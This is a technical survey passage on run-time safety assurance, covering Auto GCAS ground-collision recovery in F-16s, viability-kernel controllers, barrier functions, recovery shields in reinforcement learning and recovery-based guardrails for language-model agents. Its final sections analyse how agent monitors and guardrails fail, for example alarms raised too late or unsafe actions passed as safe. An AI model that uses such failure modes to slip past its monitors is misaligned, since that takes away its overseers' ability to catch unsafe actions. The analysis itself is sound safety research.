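*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines the safe set of a fixed backup manoeuvre as the states from which flying that manoeuvre never breaks a constraint. The viability kernel also contains states from which only some other manoeuvre keeps the system within its constraints.

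In the 45-degree dive, a pull-up at 8 g uses only 815 feet, so a recovery could begin as low as 1,946 feet. Between 1,946 and 2,536 feet the aircraft is still in the kernel, but the 5 g manoeuvre would fail. Auto GCAS has to take over before the aircraft enters this band, so using the smaller set makes the system act about one second earlier than necessary.

That second matters little for an agile fighter, but the difference would be much larger for a heavy aircraft. Suppose a transport aircraft flies level at 400 feet per second towards a long ridge that rises 2,000 feet above it, and can climb at an angle of only 5 degrees. A system that can only climb straight ahead must take over nearly 23,000 feet, or 57 seconds, before the ridge. A level turn at 30 degrees of bank has a radius of about 8,600 feet, so a system that can also turn could wait until the ridge was about 22 seconds away.

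Trombetta's system for such aircraft therefore predicts three or five escape paths. It waits until all of them are about to meet the terrain, then flies the one with the most time left. He compared these paths with mathematically optimal escapes, which took too long to compute in flight. He concluded that three paths were acceptable if each included a climb.

Checking a single manoeuvre takes far less computing than finding the kernel, and the manoeuvre is easier to test. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. However, a system with a true failure rate of 0.18 per cent would complete that many recoveries without a failure about one time in twenty. The tests also cannot represent every fault that may occur in service.

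### How the design requirements set the timing

Shapiro lists three requirements in order of priority.

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, practise air combat and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

The first requirement limits how hard the aircraft may pull, which affects how much height a recovery needs. The second prevents the system from taking over while the pilot still has time to act, and the third requires it to take over before the manoeuvre would fail. The system must therefore take over at the last moment when the manoeuvre still works.

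A larger safety margin would prevent more collisions, but it would also interfere with normal flying. Suppose a pilot attacks a ground target in the 30-degree dive from the table and plans to pull up at 1,600 feet. A system that acts at 1,455 feet doesn't interrupt the attack. With an extra margin of 300 feet, it would act at 1,755 feet and interrupt every such attack. Because preventing collisions comes last in priority, the designers must keep the margin small, even though a large error in the map or the prediction could then cause a crash.

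ACAS X handles a similar conflict by weighing a penalty for alerts against one for near-collisions. The developers of Auto GCAS instead worked on making the prediction more accurate. DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) describes changes to the predictions, recoveries and height margins that gave more protection with fewer unnecessary interventions. The pilot can also end a recovery at any time, which protects against a false alarm but allows a disoriented pilot to cancel a recovery he needs.

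### The save of an unconscious pilot

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

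The student told Thuloweit that he woke to the word "recover", saw the ground approaching and immediately began to pull up. By then Auto GCAS had already started its manoeuvre. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, he added to the pull as he regained consciousness. The instructor could not tell whether the system or the student had saved the aircraft until the cockpit recording showed, after the flight, that the system had acted first. The recording cannot show whether the student, waking seconds from the ground, would have rolled upright and pulled up in time by himself.

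### Counting the saves

The published counts are below. Two come from AFRL, whose page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the higher one.

| Source | Date | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro | 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| AFRL, article on a safety commission | Between July 2020 and summer 2022 | 10 | 11 |
| AFRL, page on the system | Undated | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin | Undated | 12 | 13 |

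The last three counts rise by one each time, so they may date from different years. Lockheed Martin's page is hard to date because it gives the highest count but still describes the F-35's introduction in 2019 as a future event.

DefenceTalk reports 34 ground collisions of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, about 2.6 a year, with 24 deaths. AFRL's 10 saves by July 2020 come to about 1.7 a year. The rates are close enough to make the saves plausible, but the first covers all the Air Force's F-16s and the second only the roughly 600 with the system. A proper comparison would need the hours flown by each group. According to Shapiro, an earlier study of these accidents was unusable because it lacked flying hours, until the Air Force doctor Pete Mapes obtained them and made the case for installing Auto GCAS.

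The sources also differ on how common ground collisions were. Lockheed Martin attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses to them, while AFRL attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to them. Lockheed Martin's figure may cover more types of aircraft. Both attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions.

The number of pilots saved probably overstates the deaths prevented, because it seems to include everyone on board, and some pilots would have ejected. At the rate of 24 deaths in 34 collisions, 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people, not 13.

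### Saves without a control group

Nobody has compared similar groups of pilots flying with and without Auto GCAS. Investigators have to decide after each recovery whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is difficult. *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (NOWnews, 2026) reports that a Taiwanese F-16 pilot lost consciousness in December 2025 and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. Another pilot's radio calls woke him, and he recovered without Auto GCAS, which his aircraft did not have. If Auto GCAS had taken over a little earlier in the same dive, the recovery could have been recorded as a save, even though the pilot would have recovered without it.

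Other pilots have died because they did not regain consciousness in time, including, according to NOWnews, two Taiwanese F-16 pilots between 2020 and 2022. The evidence that Auto GCAS has saved lives is therefore strong, but the number of lives saved is uncertain. AFRL claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal ground collisions but gives no calculation.

### When the system fails with the instruments

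On 6 May 2023, an F-16 equipped with Auto GCAS crashed near Osan in South Korea. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024) reports that a partial power failure began 11 seconds after take-off. The failure disabled the navigation system, parts of the pilot's displays and Auto GCAS within half a minute. The pilot was in thick cloud with contradictory instruments and could not tell which way was up. He ejected safely at 710 feet.

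Disorientation is one of the dangers Auto GCAS is meant to guard against, but here the fault that disoriented the pilot also disabled Auto GCAS. A backup controller cannot help if it depends on the same power supply or sensors as the failed equipment.

Another F-16 from the same base crashed off South Korea in December 2023. Its satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in cloud, and the pilot ejected, according to *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024). The article does not mention Auto GCAS, but Auto GCAS needs the aircraft's position and orientation, so it probably would not have worked either.

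A Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS disappeared on 6 January 2026 after its mission computer failed, and Taiwan's air force asked the United States to install the system faster. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that installation is difficult because these older aircraft have analogue flight controls. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS could not have prevented this accident, because it takes its data from the mission computer.

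### Adding protection against other aircraft

Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL says cause about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. A combined system, Auto ICAS, predicts last-moment manoeuvres to avoid both the ground and other aircraft. Avoiding another aircraft is harder because, unlike mapped terrain, it moves and may turn the same way to escape. Aircraft with Auto ICAS therefore exchange their positions and speeds over a data link to choose compatible manoeuvres.

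AFRL successfully flight-tested Auto ICAS in 2017, but the data link used in those tests was unsuitable for service and needs a fast, encrypted replacement. AFRL expected the same obstacle on the F-35, for which it planned tests in 2022. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, describes the combined system as developed but reports no entry into service. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which covers the system in a review of aircraft collision avoidance, does not report one either. Auto GCAS, which avoids only the ground, is still spreading. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting it to the Super Hornet and the Growler.

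## Returning to safety after a constraint has been broken

Auto GCAS begins its pull-up, which pilots call a recovery, while the aircraft can still avoid the ground. A guarantee based on the viability kernel covers only states like this, from which the system can still avoid breaking its constraints. If a gust, a sensor error or an unforeseen manoeuvre pushes the system out of its kernel, the guarantee no longer applies. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) describes this problem for a lake polluted by farms. Outside the kernel, even the strictest control leads to either an over-fertilised lake or farming that cannot continue. The paper concludes that one must then study the system's resilience or redefine the problem.

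### An aircraft controller that looks for a way back

Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, designed a controller that tries to return the system to the kernel when something in the environment has forced it out. The controller can advise pilots by itself or supervise ACAS X. It reuses the proofs from the 2017 analysis of ACAS X, by several of the same researchers, which found states where ACAS X gave dangerous advice although safe advice existed.

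The controller has a library of seven plans. Each consists of one or two advisories and ends with the strongest climb or descent, which then continues indefinitely. For example, one plan tells the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and one second later at 2,500 or more. As in the earlier proofs, a plan is safe if it prevents a near mid-air collision for every pilot response the model permits.

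Once a second, the controller tests each plan in two cases. In the first, ACAS X acts freely for another second before the plan begins. In the second, the plan begins at once. Both tests include the pilot's reaction time and any earlier advice the pilot has not yet carried out. The results divide the states into four regions.

| Region | Meaning | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Safeable | Some plan still works if it begins a second later | Lets ACAS X choose |
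| Critical | Some plan works, but only if it begins now | Allows only advice that belongs to a safe plan |
| Unsafe | No plan guarantees safety, but a collision may not happen | Chooses the plan with the largest guaranteed separation |
| Fail | A collision has happened or is unavoidable | The same |

The safeable and critical regions together serve as the viability kernel. They may be smaller than the true kernel because the controller checks only seven plans.

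### Why the controller stays inside

The proof needs a safety test with two properties. First, a plan that passes must keep the aircraft apart at all future times if the aircraft and pilots behave as the model assumes. Second, if a plan passes now, the part not yet flown must pass at every later moment.

Suppose the present state is safeable. Whatever ACAS X does in the next second, a safe plan can still begin afterwards, so the next state is safeable or critical. In a critical state, the controller begins a safe plan, and a second later the rest of that plan still passes the test. The aircraft therefore never enter the unsafe region while the assumptions hold. If the rest of a plan fails the test, one of the assumptions must have been false.

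### What it does when no plan is safe

Sensor noise or an unexpected manoeuvre can put the aircraft in a state that the model ruled out. If the state is critical, the controller can switch to any plan that passes. If it is unsafe, the controller calculates the smallest vertical separation that could occur under each plan and chooses the plan with the largest value.

Suppose two aircraft fly level, with the intruder 30 feet higher, and will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally in 8 seconds. The pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity, which moves the aircraft about 36 feet up or down in the remaining 3 seconds. A climb would leave 6 feet of vertical separation at that moment, and a descent would leave 66. Neither reaches the required 100 feet, so the controller advises a descent because it leaves more separation.

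The controller repeats its tests every second. If, two seconds later, the intruder starts to climb at 10 feet per second and the controller predicts that the climb will continue, the same descent yields 126 feet. A safe plan exists again, and the aircraft are back in the kernel. The controller could not have brought them back through its own actions, so the return depended on the intruder.

The rule ranks plans only by their worst case. A plan that always gives 66 feet of separation, which still counts as a near mid-air collision, therefore ranks above one that usually gives 300 feet but might give 10.

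### Collision rates

Kouskoulas and colleagues tested the controller in simulation with Run 14 of ACAS X, the latest version in May 2016. They chose encounters that passed through critical states in which ACAS X alone gave unsafe advice. When sensor errors stayed within the model's assumptions, the controller prevented every near mid-air collision.

They then added realistic noise but left the controller set to expect perfect sensors. In one encounter, the estimated horizontal distance jumped from 50 feet to 800. Over 12,109 encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions was about 90 per cent with ACAS X alone, about 45 per cent when the controller corrected ACAS X's scores, and lower still when the controller worked alone. The first rate is so high because the researchers had picked encounters that ACAS X handled badly.

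In 500,000 more typical encounters, also with unmodelled noise, the controller lowered the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision by 3.6 per cent, from 0.000169 to 0.000163. The reported standard deviations are 0.0000025 and 0.0000023, so the difference could be due to chance. The results show that the controller helps when its assumptions fail, but they don't distinguish encounters in which it found a way back into the kernel from those in which it only increased the separation.

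### Capture basins

Viability theory covers the more general problem of finding which states allow a return. In *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach*, Aubin defines the capture basin of a target as the set of states from which some trajectory reaches the target in finite time. The viable-capture basin contains only the states from which a trajectory can do so without first leaving a second set.

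To study recovery, a designer can take the kernel of the broken rule as the target and require the system to avoid a crash on the way there. The states from which this is possible form the viable-capture basin. For the car that may reverse after breaking the 3-metre rule, these are all the states from which it can still avoid the wall. A designer can also set a deadline for recovery. *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies* (2025) computes the states from which a production system can reach its viability kernel by a given time.

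*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) explains that a small change to a standard grid algorithm for viability kernels makes it compute capture basins. The modified algorithm may miss states from which a return is possible. This is a more cautious error than that of the original, which may include states outside the kernel. Extensions of the method also give the shortest time to reach the target.

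### The minimal time of crisis

A fast return isn't necessarily the one with the least time in violation. Doyen and Saint-Pierre (1997), in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*, defined the time of crisis of a starting state as

the smallest total time that any trajectory from that state spends outside the permitted set.

The minimal time of crisis is zero inside the viability kernel. Suppose a fishing fleet must land at least 200 tonnes a year to cover its costs. Each year the stock grows by the amount in the table and shrinks by the catch. Any year with a catch below 200 tonnes is a year of crisis.

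| Stock | Growth in a year | Minimal time of crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tonnes or more | 200 tonnes | 0 years |
| 300 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 1 year |
| 200 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 2 years |
| 100 tonnes | 0 | Infinite |

At 400 tonnes, the fleet can land 200 tonnes a year indefinitely. At 300 tonnes, it could meet its target for two more years, but that would leave only 100 tonnes, too few to breed. If it immediately stops fishing for a year, the stock returns to 400 tonnes. To keep the crisis short, the fleet therefore has to miss its target while it could still meet it. A policy that only postpones missing the target would keep fishing for those two years.

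Bene, Doyen and Gabay (2001) used the time of crisis as an indicator of overexploitation in a fishery model. They also identified cases of irreversible overexploitation linked to the extinction of the resource, like that of the 100-tonne stock in the example.

A system can also leave and re-enter the permitted set several times before it reaches the kernel. If one route reaches the kernel in three years, all in violation, and another takes six years with only two in violation, the second has the shorter time of crisis. *Minimal time crisis versus minimum time to reach a viability kernel* compares the two objectives in a predator-prey model where the controller can change the predators' death rate.

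The time of crisis does not measure the size of a violation. A year with a catch of 199 tonnes counts as a full year of crisis, just as a year with no catch does. Bayen and Rapaport (2017), in *About the minimal time crisis problem*, identify the resulting jump at the edge of the permitted set as an essential feature of the optimisation problem.

### Predictive control barrier functions

Predictive control barrier functions measure the size of violations as well as their duration. Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced them in 2022, and Didier and Zeilinger developed a faster version in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024). Both build on the soft-constrained predictive safety filter, which balances reducing violations against following the proposed action and so may let a violation continue indefinitely.

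The 2022 method separates the two aims. In each control cycle, it first ignores the proposed action and finds the plan with the smallest total violation:

h(x) = minimum of ξ₀ + ξ₁ + … + ξ_{N−1} + α · ξ_N.

Here ξ₀ to ξ_{N−1} are the slack variables for the planned steps. The last term measures how far the end of the plan is from a known invariant set, and α is a large weight. A second optimisation then finds the action closest to the proposed one among the plans that need no more slack than the first optimisation found.

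Suppose the best plan breaks a limit by 3, 2 and 1 metres in successive steps and then obeys it, so h, the total violation, is 6. After one step, the rest of the plan has violations of 2 and 1 metres, so h is at most 3. This bound falls to 1 and then to 0, when the system is back in the safe set.

This argument fails if the system is within its limits now but will break them later. If the planned violations are 0, 2 and 1 metres, they still add up to 3 after the first step, because that step removes only the 0. The method therefore makes the limits slightly stricter for steps further ahead. As a planned violation comes closer, the limit that applies to it loosens, and h falls a little. If the plan ends outside the invariant set, a second barrier function, which the designer must supply, ensures that the last term can fall.

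Without further disturbances, the system is then guaranteed to converge to the safe set from any state in a larger region around it, and to stay in the safe set once inside. There is no guaranteed limit on how long convergence takes. The larger region consists of the states where h is below a certain value, so a large enough disturbance can still push the system out of it.

### A learned approximation

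Didier and Zeilinger trained a neural network to estimate h, so the filter has to look only one step ahead. At each step, the filter requires the estimate to fall by at least a chosen fraction of the largest possible fall. Some action always meets this condition. A smaller fraction gives the proposed action more influence but slows the return to safety.

With an estimation error of at most ε, the change in the true h in one step is at most

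−(fraction × guaranteed fall) + 4ε + effect of the disturbance.

The first term can outweigh the others when the system is far from the safe set, but the guaranteed fall becomes small as the system gets close, and progress may stop. The system therefore converges only to a neighbourhood of the safe set, and the neighbourhood's size depends on the errors and disturbances. The proof also assumes that the errors and disturbances never push the system out of the larger region.

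In a simulation, a pendulum started too fast while the proposed action pushed it towards its angle limit. The original method and the approximation both brought it back within the limit. An ordinary soft-constrained filter did so only if its penalty on violations was large. The original method took 21 milliseconds to compute on average, and the approximation took 11.

A poorly trained network mainly caused unnecessary interventions. Since h is 0 throughout the safe set, a small positive error there makes a safe state look unsafe. Across 10,000 random states, the total change to proposed actions inside the safe set was 9.3 times as large with a deliberately small network as with the original method. Training the network on negative values inside the safe set reduced this ratio to 3.5. It fell to 1.35 when the filter also required only a fifth of the largest possible fall in h.

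In a second simulation, miniature cars drove at 3 metres per second past nine obstacles that their ordinary controller ignored. The filter kept them clear of the obstacles from all five starting points. It approved a safe action in 0.26 milliseconds and replaced an unsafe one in 37, compared with 500 for the original method. But each time step lasted only 20 milliseconds, so replacing an action would still have been too slow on a real car with the same computer. This test also concerned avoiding violations, so only the pendulum provides evidence about returning from one.

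### Penalties charged once or at every step

A penalty gives a learning algorithm an incentive to return to safety only if the penalty depends on what happens after the violation. Suppose a drone must fly above a minimum height but has drifted below it, and a cable blocks its climb. It can stay 1 metre too low for 8 seconds until the cable ends, or dive under the cable, which puts it 4 metres too low for 3 seconds. It could also stay 1 metre too low indefinitely. The table shows the total undiscounted penalty.

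| Route | 10 points once | 1 point per second | 1 point per metre in each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre too low for 8 seconds | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 metres too low for 3 seconds | 10 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 metre too low for ever | 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The one-off penalty is the same for every route, so it gives the drone no reason to return, and any reward available below the limit would keep it there. Both penalties applied at every step favour a return. A fixed penalty per second, like the time of crisis, favours the short, severe breach, while a penalty proportional to the depth, like the total slack, favours the long, mild one. If the danger is a collision with people on the ground, the deeper dive may be worse, but if it is an overheating motor, the longer breach may do more damage.

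Discounting can remove the incentive to return. Suppose the cable never ends, so the dive is the only way back. With a penalty of 1 point per metre at each step and a discount factor of 0.9, staying 1 metre too low for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points. The dive adds up to 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 10.8, so the best policy stays below the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy dives, because staying adds up to 100 points and the dive to about 11.9. This is why Ganai and colleagues need a discount factor close to 1 to prove that a policy returns whenever it can.

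*Viability of Future Actions* notes that its results on penalties hold whether or not a failure ends the run. If the run continues, the system can return to the kernel after passing through the failure set, and each further step in the failure set can incur a penalty. But the paper's safety criterion covers only a policy's actions inside the kernel, so it does not determine how quickly the policy returns.

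### Recovery-based shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a "recovery" policy often takes over before a violation, as Auto GCAS does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that requires the designer to supply a backup policy and an invariant set. At every step, a shield takes the learned policy, the backup policy and a risk level, and returns the action to carry out. The algorithm uses the outcome to improve a Gaussian-process model, which predicts the system's motion and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then trains the learned policy on simulated runs in this model.

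*RECREG* also learns the backup policy. The shield allows a proposed action at step t if taking it and then following the backup policy would keep the probability of ever failing below ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The thresholds ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … must add up to no more than ε, the total risk allowed. The backup policy's risk from the start must be below ε, but the policy doesn't have to be the safest possible.

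The paper concludes that the total risk stays within ε, but its proof leaves out the risk incurred while the backup policy is running, before the first proposed action is accepted. If ε is 5 per cent and the backup policy starts with a 4 per cent risk, the agent could survive that risk and then take on nearly 5 per cent more through later actions, so the total could approach 9 per cent. This problem does not arise if the backup policy is perfectly safe from the start.

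In the theory, failure is permanent. Once the agent has broken the constraint, every future counts as equally unsafe, so the backup policy has no basis for choosing one action over another. A penalty applied only once has the same effect.

The researchers tested two learning versions on nine small tasks, with ten training runs each. One version estimates the risk from a learned model, and the other estimates it directly from experience. The table shows the percentage of safe episodes at the end of training for four of the tasks. "Fixed penalty" is an ordinary learning algorithm with a constant penalty for violations, and "multiplier" is the Lagrangian version of PPO.

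| Task | Required | *RECREG*, no model | *RECREG*, learned model | Fixed penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a data buffer from emptying | 96 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| Slippery bridge, second version | 99 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.9 |
| Colour bomb grid, second version | 99 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 93.8 |
| Small Pacman game | 99 | 89.4 | 98.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |

The paper reports that its method matched the required safety level in almost all cases, but in its published averages each version fell short in four of the nine tasks, sometimes only slightly. In Pacman, the version with a learned model was nearly safe enough but earned a reward of only 0.06, compared with 0.91 for the version without a model. When the shield was given the true movement probabilities, 99.7 per cent of episodes were safe and the reward was 0.995. Learning the risks, rather than the rule for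 switching policies, is therefore the main difficulty in Pacman.

For larger tasks, the researchers combined the shield with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model from images and trains the agent inside it. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface only with a rescued diver, never run out of oxygen and avoid being hit. Over five runs, the shielded agent averaged 3,140 points with a violation rate of 0.00044. An unshielded agent averaged 2,440 points with a rate of 0.00053, and an agent with an earlier model-based shield averaged 2,350 points with a rate of 0.00042. Scores varied widely between runs, so the advantage in points is uncertain, and the new shield was no safer than the earlier one.

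Compared with the unshielded agent, the shield lowered the violation rate by 89 to 96 per cent and the reward by 22 to 62 per cent in three Safety Gym tasks. A robot in Safety Gym can drive out of a hazard, so a lower rate may mean that it enters hazards less often or leaves them sooner, and the published rates do not distinguish between the two.

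## Guardrails for language-model agents: refusing or recovering

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as clicking a button, running code or steering a vehicle. Developers usually protect such agents with guardrails, programs that check the model's inputs or outputs and block those that appear unsafe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail that replaces a risky action with a safer one, as the safety filters on the race car do.

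### Why refusing can be unsafe

An ordinary guardrail classifies each output on its own. This suits a chatbot, because the harm is in the text and withholding the text prevents it. But an agent's action may look harmless and still make harm unavoidable several steps later. A guardrail that judges the action only by its immediate result has the same weakness as the one-step crash check described in the first section.

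In the driving task of Pandya and colleagues, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 metres per second and cannot brake. Every half second, a language model chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead, and the tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. If a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres lies directly ahead, the car must start turning at least 8.4 metres before its edge to avoid it. If the car is 12 metres from the edge and drives straight for one step, it ends up 7 metres away. A check of the next state allows this action because the car has not hit anything, but the car can no longer avoid the obstacle.

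Refusing a command is safe only if the system can remain indefinitely in the state where the refusal leaves it, as a parked car can. If a guardrail blocks a moving car's steering command and sends nothing in its place, the car keeps moving. Similarly, if a software agent has taken a company's website offline to move its database to a new server, a guardrail that then blocks every further command leaves the website offline.

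### Learning a safety value from text

Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes rather than wording. The designer supplies a margin ℓ, which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. In the driving task, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the track. The simulator calculates it from the car's true position, so nobody has to label sentences as safe or unsafe.

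The agent itself receives only a written description of the distances and angles. Pandya and colleagues therefore use the language model's internal representation of its recent observations and actions, z, as the state. The safety value of this state is

V(z) = max over policies of the smallest ℓ that will ever occur.

This is the reachability value from the Safety Gym section with its sign reversed, so the safe states are those with a value of 0 or more.

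The guardrail learns an estimate Q(z, a) for each action a by reinforcement learning. Training moves the estimate towards

(1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) },

where s′ is the next true state, z′ is its representation and the discount factor γ is 0.99. In the example with the obstacle 12 metres ahead, and without discounting, turning at once has a value of about 3, because the car clears the obstacle by 3 metres. Driving straight has a value of about −1, because even the hardest turn afterwards would take the car's path a metre inside the obstacle. At run time, the guardrail passes the agent's proposed action if its estimate is positive. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest estimate.

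The guardrail is a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model. Its output scores for the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) serve directly as the estimates. When the guardrail writes a sentence, each token counts as an action, but the simulated world advances only with the token that ends the sentence.

Reinforcement learning can make a language model produce gibberish. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for departing from the original model. Pandya and colleagues avoided that penalty because it would shift the safety estimates, whose sign would then no longer separate safe actions from unsafe ones. They instead restricted the guardrail to the most likely tokens, which together make up 90 per cent of the original model's probability. When generating full sentences, they also combined the safety estimates with the original model's scores.

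Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee of safety. Their definition also assumes that each representation corresponds to a single true state, although two different situations can produce the same text. When outcomes are random, their equation averages the values of the possible next states. An action that leads to a value of 1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise can therefore score 0.8 and pass, despite a 10 per cent chance of making failure unavoidable. This problem does not arise in the driving simulator, where each action has only one outcome.

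### Driving without and with another model

In the first test, each controller steered the car for the whole run. A run succeeded if the car reached the end of the track and failed if it hit an obstacle or left the track.

| Controller | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Controller that receives the true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| New guardrail, which receives only text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, rewarded for matching the first controller | 81.9% | 16.2% |
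| Llama-3.2-1B, rewarded by a language-model judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The controller with the true position approximates the best possible result. It still failed in 13.2 per cent of runs, probably in part because some starting positions left no way to avoid failure. The new guardrail came fairly close to that rate, although learning from text took 66 hours on one graphics processor instead of one hour. The last five models in the table were not trained for the task. They date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do unaided.

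The guardrail was much better at steering than at predicting when its steering would fail. Pandya and colleagues compared its classifications of proposed actions with what happened when it then tried to keep the car safe. It had classified as safe 44 per cent of the actions after which it failed. They attribute this to the guardrail overestimating its ability to recover. Classifying an unsafe action as safe is the more dangerous kind of error, and the result fits poorly with the paper's claim that the guardrail detects unsafe behaviour reliably.

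In the second test, the guardrail supervised three open language models of different sizes and intervened only when it predicted failure. Pandya and colleagues compared it mainly with a driving equivalent of LlamaGuard, a classifier designed for chat. They trained this equivalent on 200,000 driving examples, labelled by whether the next state was a failure, so it checked only one step ahead. Its only response to danger was to stop the simulation.

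LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, because no crash can occur after a simulation has stopped. But its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models. The new guardrail had the highest success rate with all three models, although Pandya and colleagues trained it only once, using the smallest model.

The recovery policy had succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs when it steered throughout. Paired with LlamaGuard, it hardly improved on the unprotected models, because LlamaGuard often raised the alarm too late for the policy to steer away. A recovery policy needs a monitor that accounts for how long recovery takes. Auto GCAS does this by predicting its own pull-up, and the new guardrail does so approximately by learning the monitor and the recovery together.

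### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping task, the agent must bring a cart of up to ten items below a $50 budget before checkout, and can remove at most five items. The margin is the budget minus the total price, so a cart that starts over budget is already in the failure set. The task therefore tests whether the agent can return to safety by a deadline.

Suppose the cart holds five items at 20 dollars and five at 9 dollars. Removing the five expensive items leaves 45 dollars. If the agent first removes a cheap item, the lowest total it can still reach is 56 dollars. Removing the cheap item looks like progress because it lowers the bill, but the agent can then no longer succeed.

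The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters succeeded with five, four and five carts respectively. Pandya and colleagues describe the guardrail's advantage over the Llama models as an improvement of about 25 per cent, which amounts to two or three carts. Eight carts are enough to show that the method can work on web pages, but too few to estimate how often it will.

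In the last task, the guardrail wrote advice for a driver, played by another language model. The guardrail was given the correct steering action, so the task tested only whether its wording persuaded the driver. One version of the driver had no special instructions, while the other followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise chose a different action. When the guardrail intervened only when danger was predicted, the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent for the first driver and from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent for the second.

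The guardrail adapted its wording to the second driver by stressing the danger and writing the safe action in capital letters. It intervened in 72 per cent of that driver's steps. A human driver might soon ignore such frequent warnings, and the experiment included no people.

### Penalties and budgets in language-model training

Developers can also use penalties and cost budgets to train the language model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They then maximised the average reward under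 a limit on the average cost, using the Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty on cost during training.

This limit has the weakness of every average, and the cost model adds another by giving harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs, which lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. If a harmless response costs −1 and a harmful one costs 4, a model that gives a harmful response one time in five has an average cost of 0. The infinite penalty in *The Weakest Link* prevents this, but has the drawback described in the section on penalties.

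Safe RLHF also scores each response separately, whereas an agent's later actions depend on what its earlier actions changed. Pandya and colleagues note that newer work trains agents over many steps, but to complete tasks rather than avoid harm. They train their guardrail over many steps for safety, and it can protect a model whose weights the developer cannot change.

### A kernel that always includes stopping

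*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) applies Aubin's viability theory to agents already in use. Its system, RiskGate, estimates an agent's capacity to act correctly and an upper bound on risks that a single action does not reveal. It allows an action only if the capacity exceeds the bound by a chosen margin. The hidden risks are changes in the agent's usual behaviour, unequal treatment of groups of people, and harmful sequences of harmless-looking actions. For example, five transfers of 4,800 dollars to the same account may each be normal but together suggest fraud.

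Under RiskGate, the agent is viable while three measured quantities stay within limits. As the agent approaches a limit, RiskGate can tighten its thresholds or activate STOP, which halts the agent and hands the matter to a person. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the viability kernel of this system is never empty. They add every stopped state to the permitted set and make STOP available in every state, so the controller can keep its present settings until it reaches a limit and then stop.

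The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions. It would also apply to the car heading for the obstacle if the moment after the last command counted as a permitted state. Marín and Chaudhary call the result "deliberately weak". The claim that an agent can remain within its limits without stopping is more useful, but it depends on the untested assumption that tighter thresholds correct the agent's behaviour faster than it drifts.

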